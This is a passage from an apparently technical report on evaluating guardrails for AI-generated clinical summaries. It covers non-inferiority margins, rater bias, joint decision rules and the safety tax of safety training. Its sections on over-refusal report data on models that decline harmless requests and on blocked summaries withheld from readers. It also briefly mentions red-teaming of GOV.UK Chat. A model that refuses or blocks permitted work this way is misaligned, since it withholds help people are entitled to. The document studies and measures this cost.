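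Lakens and EMA disagree about what to do when nobody can say how large a loss matters. Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. EMA considers it bad practice to pick an arbitrary margin just because a trial of feasible size can meet it, and would have the researchers acknowledge that they can't show what they hoped to. Lakens's suggestion makes sense for psychological theories that don't predict the size of an effect, but it fails for a guardrail because a hospital that measured less could accept a larger loss of quality. A hospital with the resources to rate only 50 documents would set its margin at 0.36, and the interval of −0.31 to 0.19 would pass.

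Margins expressed in standard deviations have a similar weakness, because poor measurement can make a larger loss acceptable. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compares sets of exam questions, uses a margin of 0.2 standard deviations because researchers conventionally treat smaller differences as trivial and a margin of 0.1 would require impractically large samples. If the standard deviation is 0.9 points, this margin is 0.18 points, but if inconsistent raters raise the standard deviation to 1.5, the margin grows to 0.30.

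Both regulators want researchers to fix the margin before they see any results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions inside language models, shows how to report a margin honestly when it was chosen later. A reviewer suggested 7 percentage points after the researchers had inspected the main outcomes. All five intervals fell within that margin, but the paper labels the result exploratory and says that nobody had independently established that 7 points was negligible. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops statistical methods that can control the error rate when the margin is chosen after seeing the data, but these methods can't establish that readers would accept the loss.

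A team can also report the narrowest margin its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a study with more than 11,000 paired trials. For the hospital, this margin would be 0.15 with 400 documents and 0.31 with 50. Another hospital could then compare that figure with its own margin.

### Who should set it

The people who built the guardrail benefit from a wide margin, so they shouldn't choose it alone. EMA recommends consulting experts in the field or patient representatives, especially where evidence is sparse. The clinic's night doctors can say how much extra reading they can manage, and patients can say how much clarity they would give up in summaries written for them. A statistician can then calculate how many documents the test needs. The hospital's clinical safety lead, or someone else accountable for the result, should approve the margin and record the reasons.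 According to EMA's older guideline, which the 2025 draft would replace, no rule for choosing a margin covers every clinical situation.

The people who set the margin, which is the largest loss of quality they will accept, may want to widen it because they expect the guardrail to make summaries safer. FDA says that an important advantage, such as better safety, may justify a wider margin for a drug if the trial shows that advantage. EMA doesn't accept an assumed advantage as a reason to widen the margin during planning, and advises researchers to test for it separately. EMA's approach is safer for a guardrail, because a team that widens the margin in advance accepts a larger loss of quality for a benefit that may never appear.

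### When poor measurement looks like success

Anything that hides a difference between the two systems, such as careless measurement, lowers the chance of success in an ordinary test for a difference but can raise it in a non-inferiority test by making the guardrail look harmless. If half the raters don't read closely enough to notice a loss of quality, a true fall of 0.2 points would appear as 0.1. With 400 documents, the interval would then typically run from −0.19 to −0.01, just inside the margin.

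Regulators use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. The EMA prefers to show it by including a third group of patients who receive a placebo. A guardrail team can get similar evidence from its attention checks if some of the planted faults are subtle, such as one missing key fact. If the raters don't give those summaries lower scores, their finding that the guardrail did no damage is weak evidence that quality has held.

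Scales on which most summaries get the top score have the same problem. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes got 5 out of 5 for correctness in 90.7% of ratings. The scale still revealed a difference, since the language model's notes got a 5 in only 65.3%. But when two summaries score 5, the scale can't show which is better, so a guardrail could remove useful detail from one without lowering its score. The scores also vary less, which narrows the interval and makes the test easier to pass. A pilot can reveal this ceiling effect in time for the team to make the top score harder to earn, include more difficult documents, or also ask raters which summary they prefer.

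### Repeated raters and uneven scales

Some raters are stricter than others. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* estimates that raters' strictness varied with a standard deviation of about 0.65 to 0.80 points, several times the hospital's margin. The study allowed for this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between systems and the variation between raters together. In the hospital's test, each rater scores both summaries of a document, so a rater's general strictness cancels out when the two scores are compared.

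A rater's opinion of the guardrail doesn't cancel out. One doctor may dislike its clipped sentences in every document, while another doesn't mind them. Suppose four doctors each rate 100 documents, and the average change each would report over many documents has a standard deviation of 0.15 across doctors. The standard error rises from 0.045 to √(0.045² + 0.15²/4), or 0.087, and the interval widens to −0.23 to 0.11. A more exact calculation would widen it further because there are so few doctors. Having the same four doctors rate more documents wouldn't remove this uncertainty, but dividing the 400 documents among 12 doctors would narrow the interval to −0.18 to 0.06.

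Several ratings of one document also don't count as several documents. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, two of eight clinicians rated each of 292 pairs of summaries. That makes 584 comparisons but at most 292 independent cases. The simplest remedy is to average the ratings of each document before calculating the interval. A mixed-effects model can account for differences between both documents and raters.

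Averaging also assumes that all steps on the scale are equal, but the scores are ordinal, meaning only their order is certain. On the clinic's scale for important content, a fall from 5 to 3 means a summary has lost some useful detail, while a fall from 3 to 1 means it lacks a fact whose absence could harm the patient. Both lower the average by the same amount. The team should therefore also report how many summaries got better, stayed the same and got worse, and how many fell below 3. If the conclusion depends on treating the steps as equal, a limit on the share of summaries below 3 is easier to defend than a limit on the average.

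### Requiring every result at once

The team should keep the guardrail only if the targeted error falls and every essential dimension of quality stays within its margin. In the hospital's paired test, the share of faulty summaries fell by 6 percentage points. Suppose the ratings came out like this:

| Measure | Change | 95% interval | Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with the targeted error | −6 points | −8.9 to −3.1 | Below 0 | Yes |
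| Important content | +0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | Above −0.1 | Yes |
| Usefulness | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.03 | Above −0.2 | Yes |
| Readability | −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.04 | Above −0.2 | No |

The guardrail fails because of readability. The test shows only that readability might have fallen too far, since the true loss may well be smaller than the 0.2 margin. The hospital could repair the guardrail's broken sentences and test it again on new documents, but it shouldn't widen the margin to 0.25 after seeing the result.

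Averaging quality dimensions into one score can hide differences between them. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians compared AI-written and physician-written summaries of hospital stays, both after editing. A composite of four dimensions showed no significant difference (p = 0.46), but the AI summaries were significantly more complete, and the physicians' summaries were significantly freer of invented statements.

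*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out a joint rule of this kind for experiments at the music-streaming company Spotify. In the paper, a "guardrail metric" is any measure that must not get worse, such as podcast listening when a change is meant to increase music listening. The basic rule is to release a change only if at least one target measure improves and all the guardrail metrics are non-inferior.

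Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test adds another chance of a false success. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates that if a drug has no effect on ten independent outcomes and success on any one is enough, the chance of a false success rises from 2.5% to about 22%. The joint rule needs no such correction because it requires every test to pass. Suppose the guardrail has damaged readability by the full margin and is fine in every other respect. The hospital would wrongly keep it only if the readability test passed by mistake, which has at most a 2.5% chance, and all the other tests passed too. Requiring more tests to pass can only lower the chance of wrongly keeping the guardrail.

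But each requirement gives a good guardrail another chance to fail. If the tests of four quality dimensions and the error rate each have 80% power and are independent, a good guardrail has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that the chance is below 11% with ten guardrail metrics. Ratings of the same summaries are usually correlated, which makes the loss of power smaller.

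Schultzberg and colleagues guarantee 80% power overall by dividing the permitted 20% chance of failure among the requirements. With five requirements, each gets 4%, so each test needs 96% power. The hospital would then need 279 documents instead of 159 if the guardrail truly changed nothing, and 570 instead of 325 if every dimension truly fell by 0.06, assuming the same margin and standard deviation throughout. The error test may need a different number. FDA rejects relaxing each test's false-positive rate as a way to recover the lost power without adding documents. A better way to limit the number of documents is to call only a few dimensions essential, before the test, and report the rest without a pass mark.

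Spotify's full rule is stricter because it also blocks a change if any of these measures gets significantly worse, even within its margin. It would block the guardrail in the 2,000-document test, where usefulness fell by a small but statistically significant 0.06. This makes sense for an app feature that should do no damage at all. But a guardrail often lowers quality somewhat, and a large enough test will detect almost any loss, so the hospital should report such a loss but base its decision on the margin.

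### Losses that an average hides

An average can stay within its margin while a few summaries become much worse. Suppose that among 400 summaries, 20 (5%) lose two points, 38 gain one and 342 don't change. The average change is (38 − 40) ÷ 400, or −0.005, with an interval of about −0.06 to 0.05. The guardrail passes easily, although 20 patients now have a much worse summary.

The ratings of the emergency handoff notes have a tail of this kind. On completeness, 12 of the 150 ratings of the language model's notes were a 2, compared with 3 of the 150 for physicians' notes. The published averages are 4.00 for the model and 4.16 for physicians, a gap of 0.16. Averages calculated from the published counts are 3.89 and 4.21, a gap of 0.32, so even a reader who cared only about averages would need the full distribution.

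The team can add a limit on large losses to the joint rule. To show that fewer than 3% of summaries lose two points or more, with the same 2.5% error rate, it must find at most five such losses among 400 summaries. Some large losses will come from inconsistent raters, who should produce about as many large gains, so the team should count both. Twenty large losses and no large gains would be strong evidence that the guardrail made some summaries worse.

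Someone should also read the summaries with large losses. In the cardiac surgery study, Gao and colleagues treated average scores of at least 3 as support for using the AI summaries as drafts for a clinician to check. Readers could not tell from the average correctness score of 3.56 that many ratings were low, or that the main cause was wrong dates in the physicians' own summaries.

### Summaries that readers never receive

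Suppose the hospital tries a filter that blocks doubtful summaries and leaves the rest unchanged. It blocks 30 of the 40 faulty summaries and 36 of the 360 sound ones. Raters who see only the 334 delivered summaries will find no loss of quality, because each is identical to its baseline version.

The test should count the 36 blocked sound summaries as a loss to readers. If a missing summary scores 1 and a sound one usually scores 4, each block loses three points. The total loss is 36 × 3, or 108 points, which averages 0.27 over all 400 documents. This is more than the margin, so the filter fails. The loss excludes the 30 blocked faulty summaries because removing them is the filter's purpose and already counts in the error test.

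The EMA takes a similar position on patients who leave a trial or stop their treatment. The analysis should typically include everyone assigned to a treatment, and researchers should generally not exclude patients with missing data by default. They should also compare how often patients leave or stop treatment in each group.

The verdict on the filter depends on the score given to a missing summary. A score of 1 is reasonable if the source is a 200-page record, but a missing summary of a seven-sentence note might deserve a 2. With a score of 2, the average loss would be 0.18, just inside the margin, though its interval would probably extend past the margin. The team should set this score before the test, perhaps with different values for short and long sources. It should also report the number of withheld summaries separately, because the loss will grow if the filter blocks more in daily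 use than it did in the test.

### Weighing harm against quality

Setting separate limits for harm and quality can produce odd decisions. A guardrail that removes nearly all invented drugs but lowers usefulness by 0.25 would fail, while one that removes very few and lowers usefulness by 0.05 could pass. A team that cares about the total effect on patients might instead score harm and quality on one scale and keep the guardrail with the best balance.

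The filter stops 30 faulty summaries and reduces usefulness to readers by 108 points, or 3.6 points for each faulty summary stopped. It also withholds 36 sound summaries, or 1.2 for each faulty one stopped. If the targeted error is an invented drug that could lead to a wrong prescription, most doctors would probably accept losing 1.2 sound summaries to prevent it. The filter would then be worth using, although it fails the usefulness limit. If the error is a wrong appointment date, the filter probably isn't worth using.

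Agreeing on the weights is difficult. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that designing a single combined measure of this kind, which technology companies call an overall evaluation criterion, usually takes long research and strong agreement within the organisation. They add that a complicated formula makes results hard to understand. The FDA also warns that when an outcome combines several events, a treatment can improve the total by preventing minor events while making a more serious one more common.

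People don't have to agree on one set of weights if every proposed set gives the same result. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) applies this idea to medical trials whose outcomes can reasonably be ranked in different ways. It requires a treatment to show a benefit under every ranking the researchers listed in advance, and the overall p-value is the largest of the individual ones. As with the joint rule, this needs no correction for multiple tests. Suppose the hospital's doctors value stopping one faulty summary at anywhere from 5 to 20 points. The filter's estimated benefit exceeds the loss in quality across that range, though the hospital would still have to check the uncertainty at 5 points. If some doctors said 2 points, the test couldn't settle the matter, and the hospital would have to resolve the disagreement itself.

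Separate limits are the better default because they are easy to check and prevent a large gain on one measure from offsetting a dangerous loss on another. They also protect readers who experience a guardrail's drawbacks but get little of its benefit. Weighing gains against losses is more appropriate when the targeted error is grave and no available guardrail stays within every limit. In that case, the hospital should choose the weights before it sees the results and keep a fixed limit on any loss that could harm a patient, such as leaving an allergy out of the summary.

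## What safety measures cost language models in use

The guardrails described so far act on the instructions for writing a summary, its text or its display. Developers also train models to be safer, often by teaching them to refuse harmful requests. Research on what models lose through this training is relevant to the wider question of how far safety and quality conflict.

### From alignment tax to safety tax

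Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described a common worry that making a model helpful, honest and harmless would reduce its performance, an effect called an "alignment tax". They tested a mild measure, a prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On a language test called Lambada, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though changing the format of the questions made a much larger difference. They warned that stronger measures might reduce performance more.

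Safety training is a stronger measure because it changes the model's weights. The resulting loss of general ability is called the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for reasoning as the model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score didn't fall.

### Two studies of reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length can undo earlier safety training, so developers often do a second round of safety training afterwards. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) concluded that this second round need not harm reasoning. They had the reasoning model R1-70B answer 50,000 harmful and harmless requests five times each, and kept the requests for which Llama-Guard, an automatic classifier, judged all five answers safe. This left 40,000 training examples with full reasoning traces. A comparison set, WJ-40K, paired the same requests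 with safe answers from GPT-3.5.

The table shows the results for R1-7B, one of the two models they trained.

| | Before | After SafeChain | After WJ-40K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 83.6% | 79.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% |
| Safe responses, StrongReject | 36.4% | 53.4% | 95.2% |
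| Safe responses, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 61.2% | 96.8% |

Models trained on SafeChain mostly kept their reasoning ability. The AIME result is a difference of two problems out of 30, and the other model, R1-8B, solved eight more. But R1-7B still responded unsafely to nearly half the StrongReject requests, so the gain in safety was modest. Llama-Guard both selected the training examples and scored the results, which may have made SafeChain look more effective than it is. Its labels matched human labels 88.2% of the time.

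Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a clear loss in reasoning ability. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. One version used examples from SafeChain, and the other used DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal. The reasoning score in the table is the average across AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The harm score is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

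| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model scoring lower on these tests than it had before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that this trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

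The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues used only plainly harmful requests from SafeChain, but more than half of the full set (22,112 of 40,000) is harmless. Those harmless examples may have helped models trained on the full set to keep reasoning towards a useful answer.

The loss of reasoning accuracy also varied between models. After training on the same SafeChain examples, DeepSeek32B, which is related to the model that wrote them, got only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions right, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B got 16 fewer right, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A larger loss of accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily come with a larger gain in safety.

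### Training that costs less reasoning

Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek32B lost little because the safety training examples resembled its own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a method, DGR, on this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before safety training, the model rewrites the reasoning and answer of each example in its own words. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the task, a filter rejects it and the original example is used instead.

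The model s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut this to 18.5%, while training on rewritten versions cut it only to 48.7%, avoiding about three-quarters of the loss. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the originals and 96.3% with the rewrites. Rewriting helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, where the reasoning score was 40.7% with the original examples and 44.1% with the rewritten ones.

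In a further experiment with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples went from none to all. This supports the idea that unfamiliar text causes the loss of reasoning, but some of the measured loss may instead be needless refusal. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on the original examples kept repeating stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They cite this habit to explain why the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the untrained model's answers. A model that refuses a mathematics problem gets no marks for it, even if it could have solved it.

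Developers can also limit how much of the model they change. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, a 2025 paper, recommends low-rank training, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the existing ones. It reports safety equal to full training, with reasoning close to the original level. Xie and colleagues got a similar result when they combined a version of this method with rewritten examples, scoring 59.2% for reasoning and 98.7% for safety. With the original examples, the same method left safety at 38.3%, so the model had apparently learned nothing from them. The two papers' results therefore conflict on whether low-rank training is enough by itself.

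SAVeR², the method of Sun and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training favours the ones that score well. At each step, the system calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety, *s*, and one that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product *s·r* is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

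new *s* = *s* − (*s·r* ÷ *r·r*) × *r*

For example, if *s* is (−1, 2) and *r* is (1, 0), then *s·r* is −1 and the new *s* is (0, 2). This removes the part of the safety change that would have reversed the gain in reasoning and keeps the rest. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and a larger step can still make reasoning worse.

SAVeR² raised the average safety score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the model's average over five general tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. The claim that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the loss of general ability is fair for that average but not for every ability, since the LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The correction seems to explain only a little of the success. Without it, the model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500 and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench.

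The performance lost to safety training depends heavily on the model and the tests. Training on STAR-1 lowered this model's score by 4 points in the same experiments, but it lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points in the study by Xie and colleagues.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful if it over-refuses, meaning it declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it may refuse to answer "How do I kill a process on my computer?" because of the word "kill". Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of these harmless requests that a model declines.

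Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a widely used test, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe, so it exposes both models that refuse everything and models that refuse nothing. The lab's version has 450 prompts and results for 81 models. The lab lists the test as saturated, so it may no longer separate the best models well.

s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts before safety training, and about half after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples. It refused 19% after training on R1-ACT, a dataset that also teaches the model to recognise harmless requests. When Xie and colleagues used only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, it refused 56%. The content of the training examples can therefore matter more than their number.

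Sun and colleagues compared over-refusal with safety for several versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without training against over-refusal | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with training against over-refusal | 22.3% | 96.0% |

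The last of the five versions has the best balance by Sun and colleagues' combined score, but it still refuses nearly five times as many harmless requests as the original model. The safety scores in the paper's main results match those of the version that refuses 47.7% of harmless requests. A developer who read only the safety and reasoning scores would miss the method's largest drawback, which is that it makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

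### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index on 1 December 2026 that counts both kinds of mistake. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes how the index combines four public tests (OR-Bench-AA, FORTRESS-AA, Iris Safety-AA and CyberSecEval-AA) with the firm's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. The launch data covered 56 models.

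The index is a weighted mean of each model's refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, with more weight on the refusal rate. The firm points out that without the compliance rate, a model that refused everything would rank first.

Models with the same combined score can still behave very differently. For example, a score might be an average that gives refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would then score 92, as would a model that refuses 90% and answers 96%. The first model refuses five times as many harmless requests as the second but complies with only a fifth as many harmful ones.

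For its index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally, without safety classifiers. This setup reflects what a determined attacker could do, but a gap between two models' scores may come from a filter around one of them rather than from the model itself.

Artificial Analysis deliberately left out data privacy, which depends heavily on context, and bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. The more important gap for summaries is that a compliance rate doesn't measure the quality of answers. It counts whether a model answered a harmless request, so a vague or incomplete answer can count as much as an excellent one.

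### Which of these costs apply to summaries

A guardrail that rewrites, deletes, blocks or flags a finished summary doesn't change the weights of the model that wrote it, so it can't cause a safety tax in that model. The reasoning losses in these studies don't predict the guardrail's side effects, which are worse text, missing summaries or extra time spent by the reader.

A guardrail that adds an instruction resembles the prompt that Askell and colleagues tested, which did little harm to large models' performance on programming and language prediction. But in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiments, asking for accuracy made several capable models' summaries too sweeping. An added instruction can therefore make summaries worse even if the model keeps its general ability.

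The studies apply more directly if a team trains its summarizer to avoid invented facts. If every training example shows the model leaving something out, it may learn to leave things out everywhere, much as models trained only on refusals learned to refuse harmless requests. The team should include examples in which the right summary is full and specific, then test the summaries for coverage as well as faithfulness.

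Over-refusal can also affect summaries directly. A model may refuse to summarize a note about an overdose or a stabbing, even though a doctor has an ordinary reason to ask. The clinic should include such notes in its test and count refusals as withheld summaries. The system also needs a rule for what to show the reader if an LLM judge refuses to check one of these summaries.

Switching off reasoning is another safety measure that could lower the quality of summaries. When Jiang and colleagues made R1-7B answer without thinking first, the share of its responses on StrongReject that were safe rose from 36.4% to 99.7%, with no additional training. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 covered more key facts than its non-reasoning counterpart, so a summarizer with reasoning switched off might omit more of them.

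*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that the evidence on the alignment tax supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable. This principle carries over to testing a guardrail on summaries.

### Running a guardrail silently

A guardrail that passes its test can still fail in daily use, where documents and readers differ from those in the test. The safest first step is to run it silently, so that it checks every live summary and records what it would have done while readers see the unaltered summaries.

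Suppose the hospital runs a blocking guardrail silently on 5,000 summaries, and it would have blocked 900. Staff review a random 200 of those and find that 110 are sound. This suggests the guardrail would have blocked about 495 sound summaries and 405 faulty ones. Staff also review 300 of the other 4,100 summaries and find six faulty ones, which suggests the guardrail would have missed about 82. The estimated catch rate is then 405 ÷ 487, or 83%.

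The second review is essential because the guardrail's records don't include the errors it missed. It also needs to be large, because six faults in 300 are consistent with a true fault rate of about 1% to 4%, so the catch rate could be from about 70% to 91%.

A silent run works best for checks on finished text. Testing an instruction this way would require the system to write a second summary that nobody sees. A silent run also can't show how readers respond to a flag or a missing summary. Readers still receive the faulty summaries during the run, so it should be short, and staff should correct any dangerous error they find.

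### Staged release and randomised comparison

After a silent run, a team can switch the guardrail on for a few readers and then for more. The UK's Government Digital Service expanded access in a similar way to GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's published guidance. The agency reports in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that the first three phases were internal and included red teaming, in which colleagues tried to make the system misbehave. About a dozen users then tried it before a private pilot with 1,000 invited users.

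Releasing in small stages limits the damage from a serious fault but can miss a less common one. If none of 12 users has a problem, a fault could still affect up to 22% of users, by the same calculation as for notes with no errors. With 1,000 users, the limit is 0.3%.

A staged release also doesn't isolate the guardrail's effect, because the users, the questions and often the model change between stages. To isolate it, the team needs to decide at random who gets the guardrail. For flags, randomising doctors is better than randomising summaries, because flags on some summaries can change how a doctor reads the rest. But 20 doctors who read 5,000 summaries then provide only 20 independent units. The team can compare reading time, how often doctors open the source, and the errors that remain in a sample of finished records, with margins set in advance as for quality ratings.

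### GOV.UK Chat's output guardrail

*Output guardrails* (2024) records a government team's decision on 9 July 2024 to add a guardrail. Red teaming had exposed problems that the developers didn't believe they could fix by changing the prompt. They considered a separate model call for each rule, one call that checked every rule, and a specially trained model. They chose a single call to GPT-4o, made after the system had written each answer. It had been accurate in testing, and it was cheaper and faster than separate calls.

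The team also had to choose in time for a live pilot, and it didn't train the specialised model that would have allowed a comparison. According to the record, missed errors were acceptable for a closed pilot, but the team would need to assess the guardrail in live use, especially its false alarms, which would restrict what the service could do. Leaving that assessment until live use is defensible for a small trial, provided that someone then measures the false alarms.

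By April 2026, GOV.UK Chat had checks on both questions and answers. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, its technical documentation, says the answer check looks for content such as personal information, advice on illegal activity and political rhetoric, and lists by number each rule that an answer triggers. A clinic could copy this design so that reviewers can calculate a false-alarm rate for each rule and loosen only the rules that raise too many false alarms.

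The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports results from two pilots, one with 10,136 users on the web and one with 641 in an app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the system into a harmful response. The rise in accuracy can't be credited to the guardrails, since the developers also improved the system and adopted newer models.

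The service answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. The published results don't separate questions that a guardrail blocked from those that went unanswered for other reasons, and they give no false-alarm rate for the output guardrail. The public therefore still doesn't know the size of the main drawback described in the 2024 record.

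The safety measures also slowed answers, which took an average of 10.7 seconds. Satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster ones. Showing each answer as the model writes it would help, but the team would first have to redesign some of its guardrails. Readers would also have to wait for a summary if its guardrail can only check the finished text.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and answer rate. Each change to the chatbot was meant to improve at least one criterion without compromising the others. This resembles the joint rule for keeping a guardrail, which requires it to reduce harm without lowering quality, but the paper doesn't specify how large a loss would have counted as a compromise. It also describes no silent run or randomised test of the guardrails.

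### Signals from readers

After release, the team can watch what readers do with the summaries, although each signal has more than one explanation:

| Signal | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer edits | The summaries contain fewer errors | Readers have stopped checking |
| Fewer complaints | Readers are satisfied | Readers have given up reporting problems |
| Fewer abandoned summaries | The summaries are more useful | Readers rely on them without opening the source |

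Surveys have a similar weakness. In the GOV.UK app pilot, 73% of respondents found the service useful, but the team analysed only 45 survey responses from 641 users. Even if those 45 were typical, the true figure could be between about 59% and 84%. People who answer a survey may also differ from those who have stopped using the service.

When readers make fewer edits to AI-generated summaries, the summaries may have improved, or the readers may be checking them less. To find out which, a hospital could compare a random sample of summaries with their sources each month, including some that nobody edited and some that the guardrail blocked. If the error rate has fallen too, the summaries have probably improved, but if it hasn't changed, readers are probably checking less.

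The team should also decide in advance which results would make it act. The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026) advises British public servants to use test results to decide whether to continue, change, pause, expand or stop a project. At the clinic, the team might pause the guardrail after one missed penicillin allergy, and change its threshold if blocked summaries rose from 5% to 8%.
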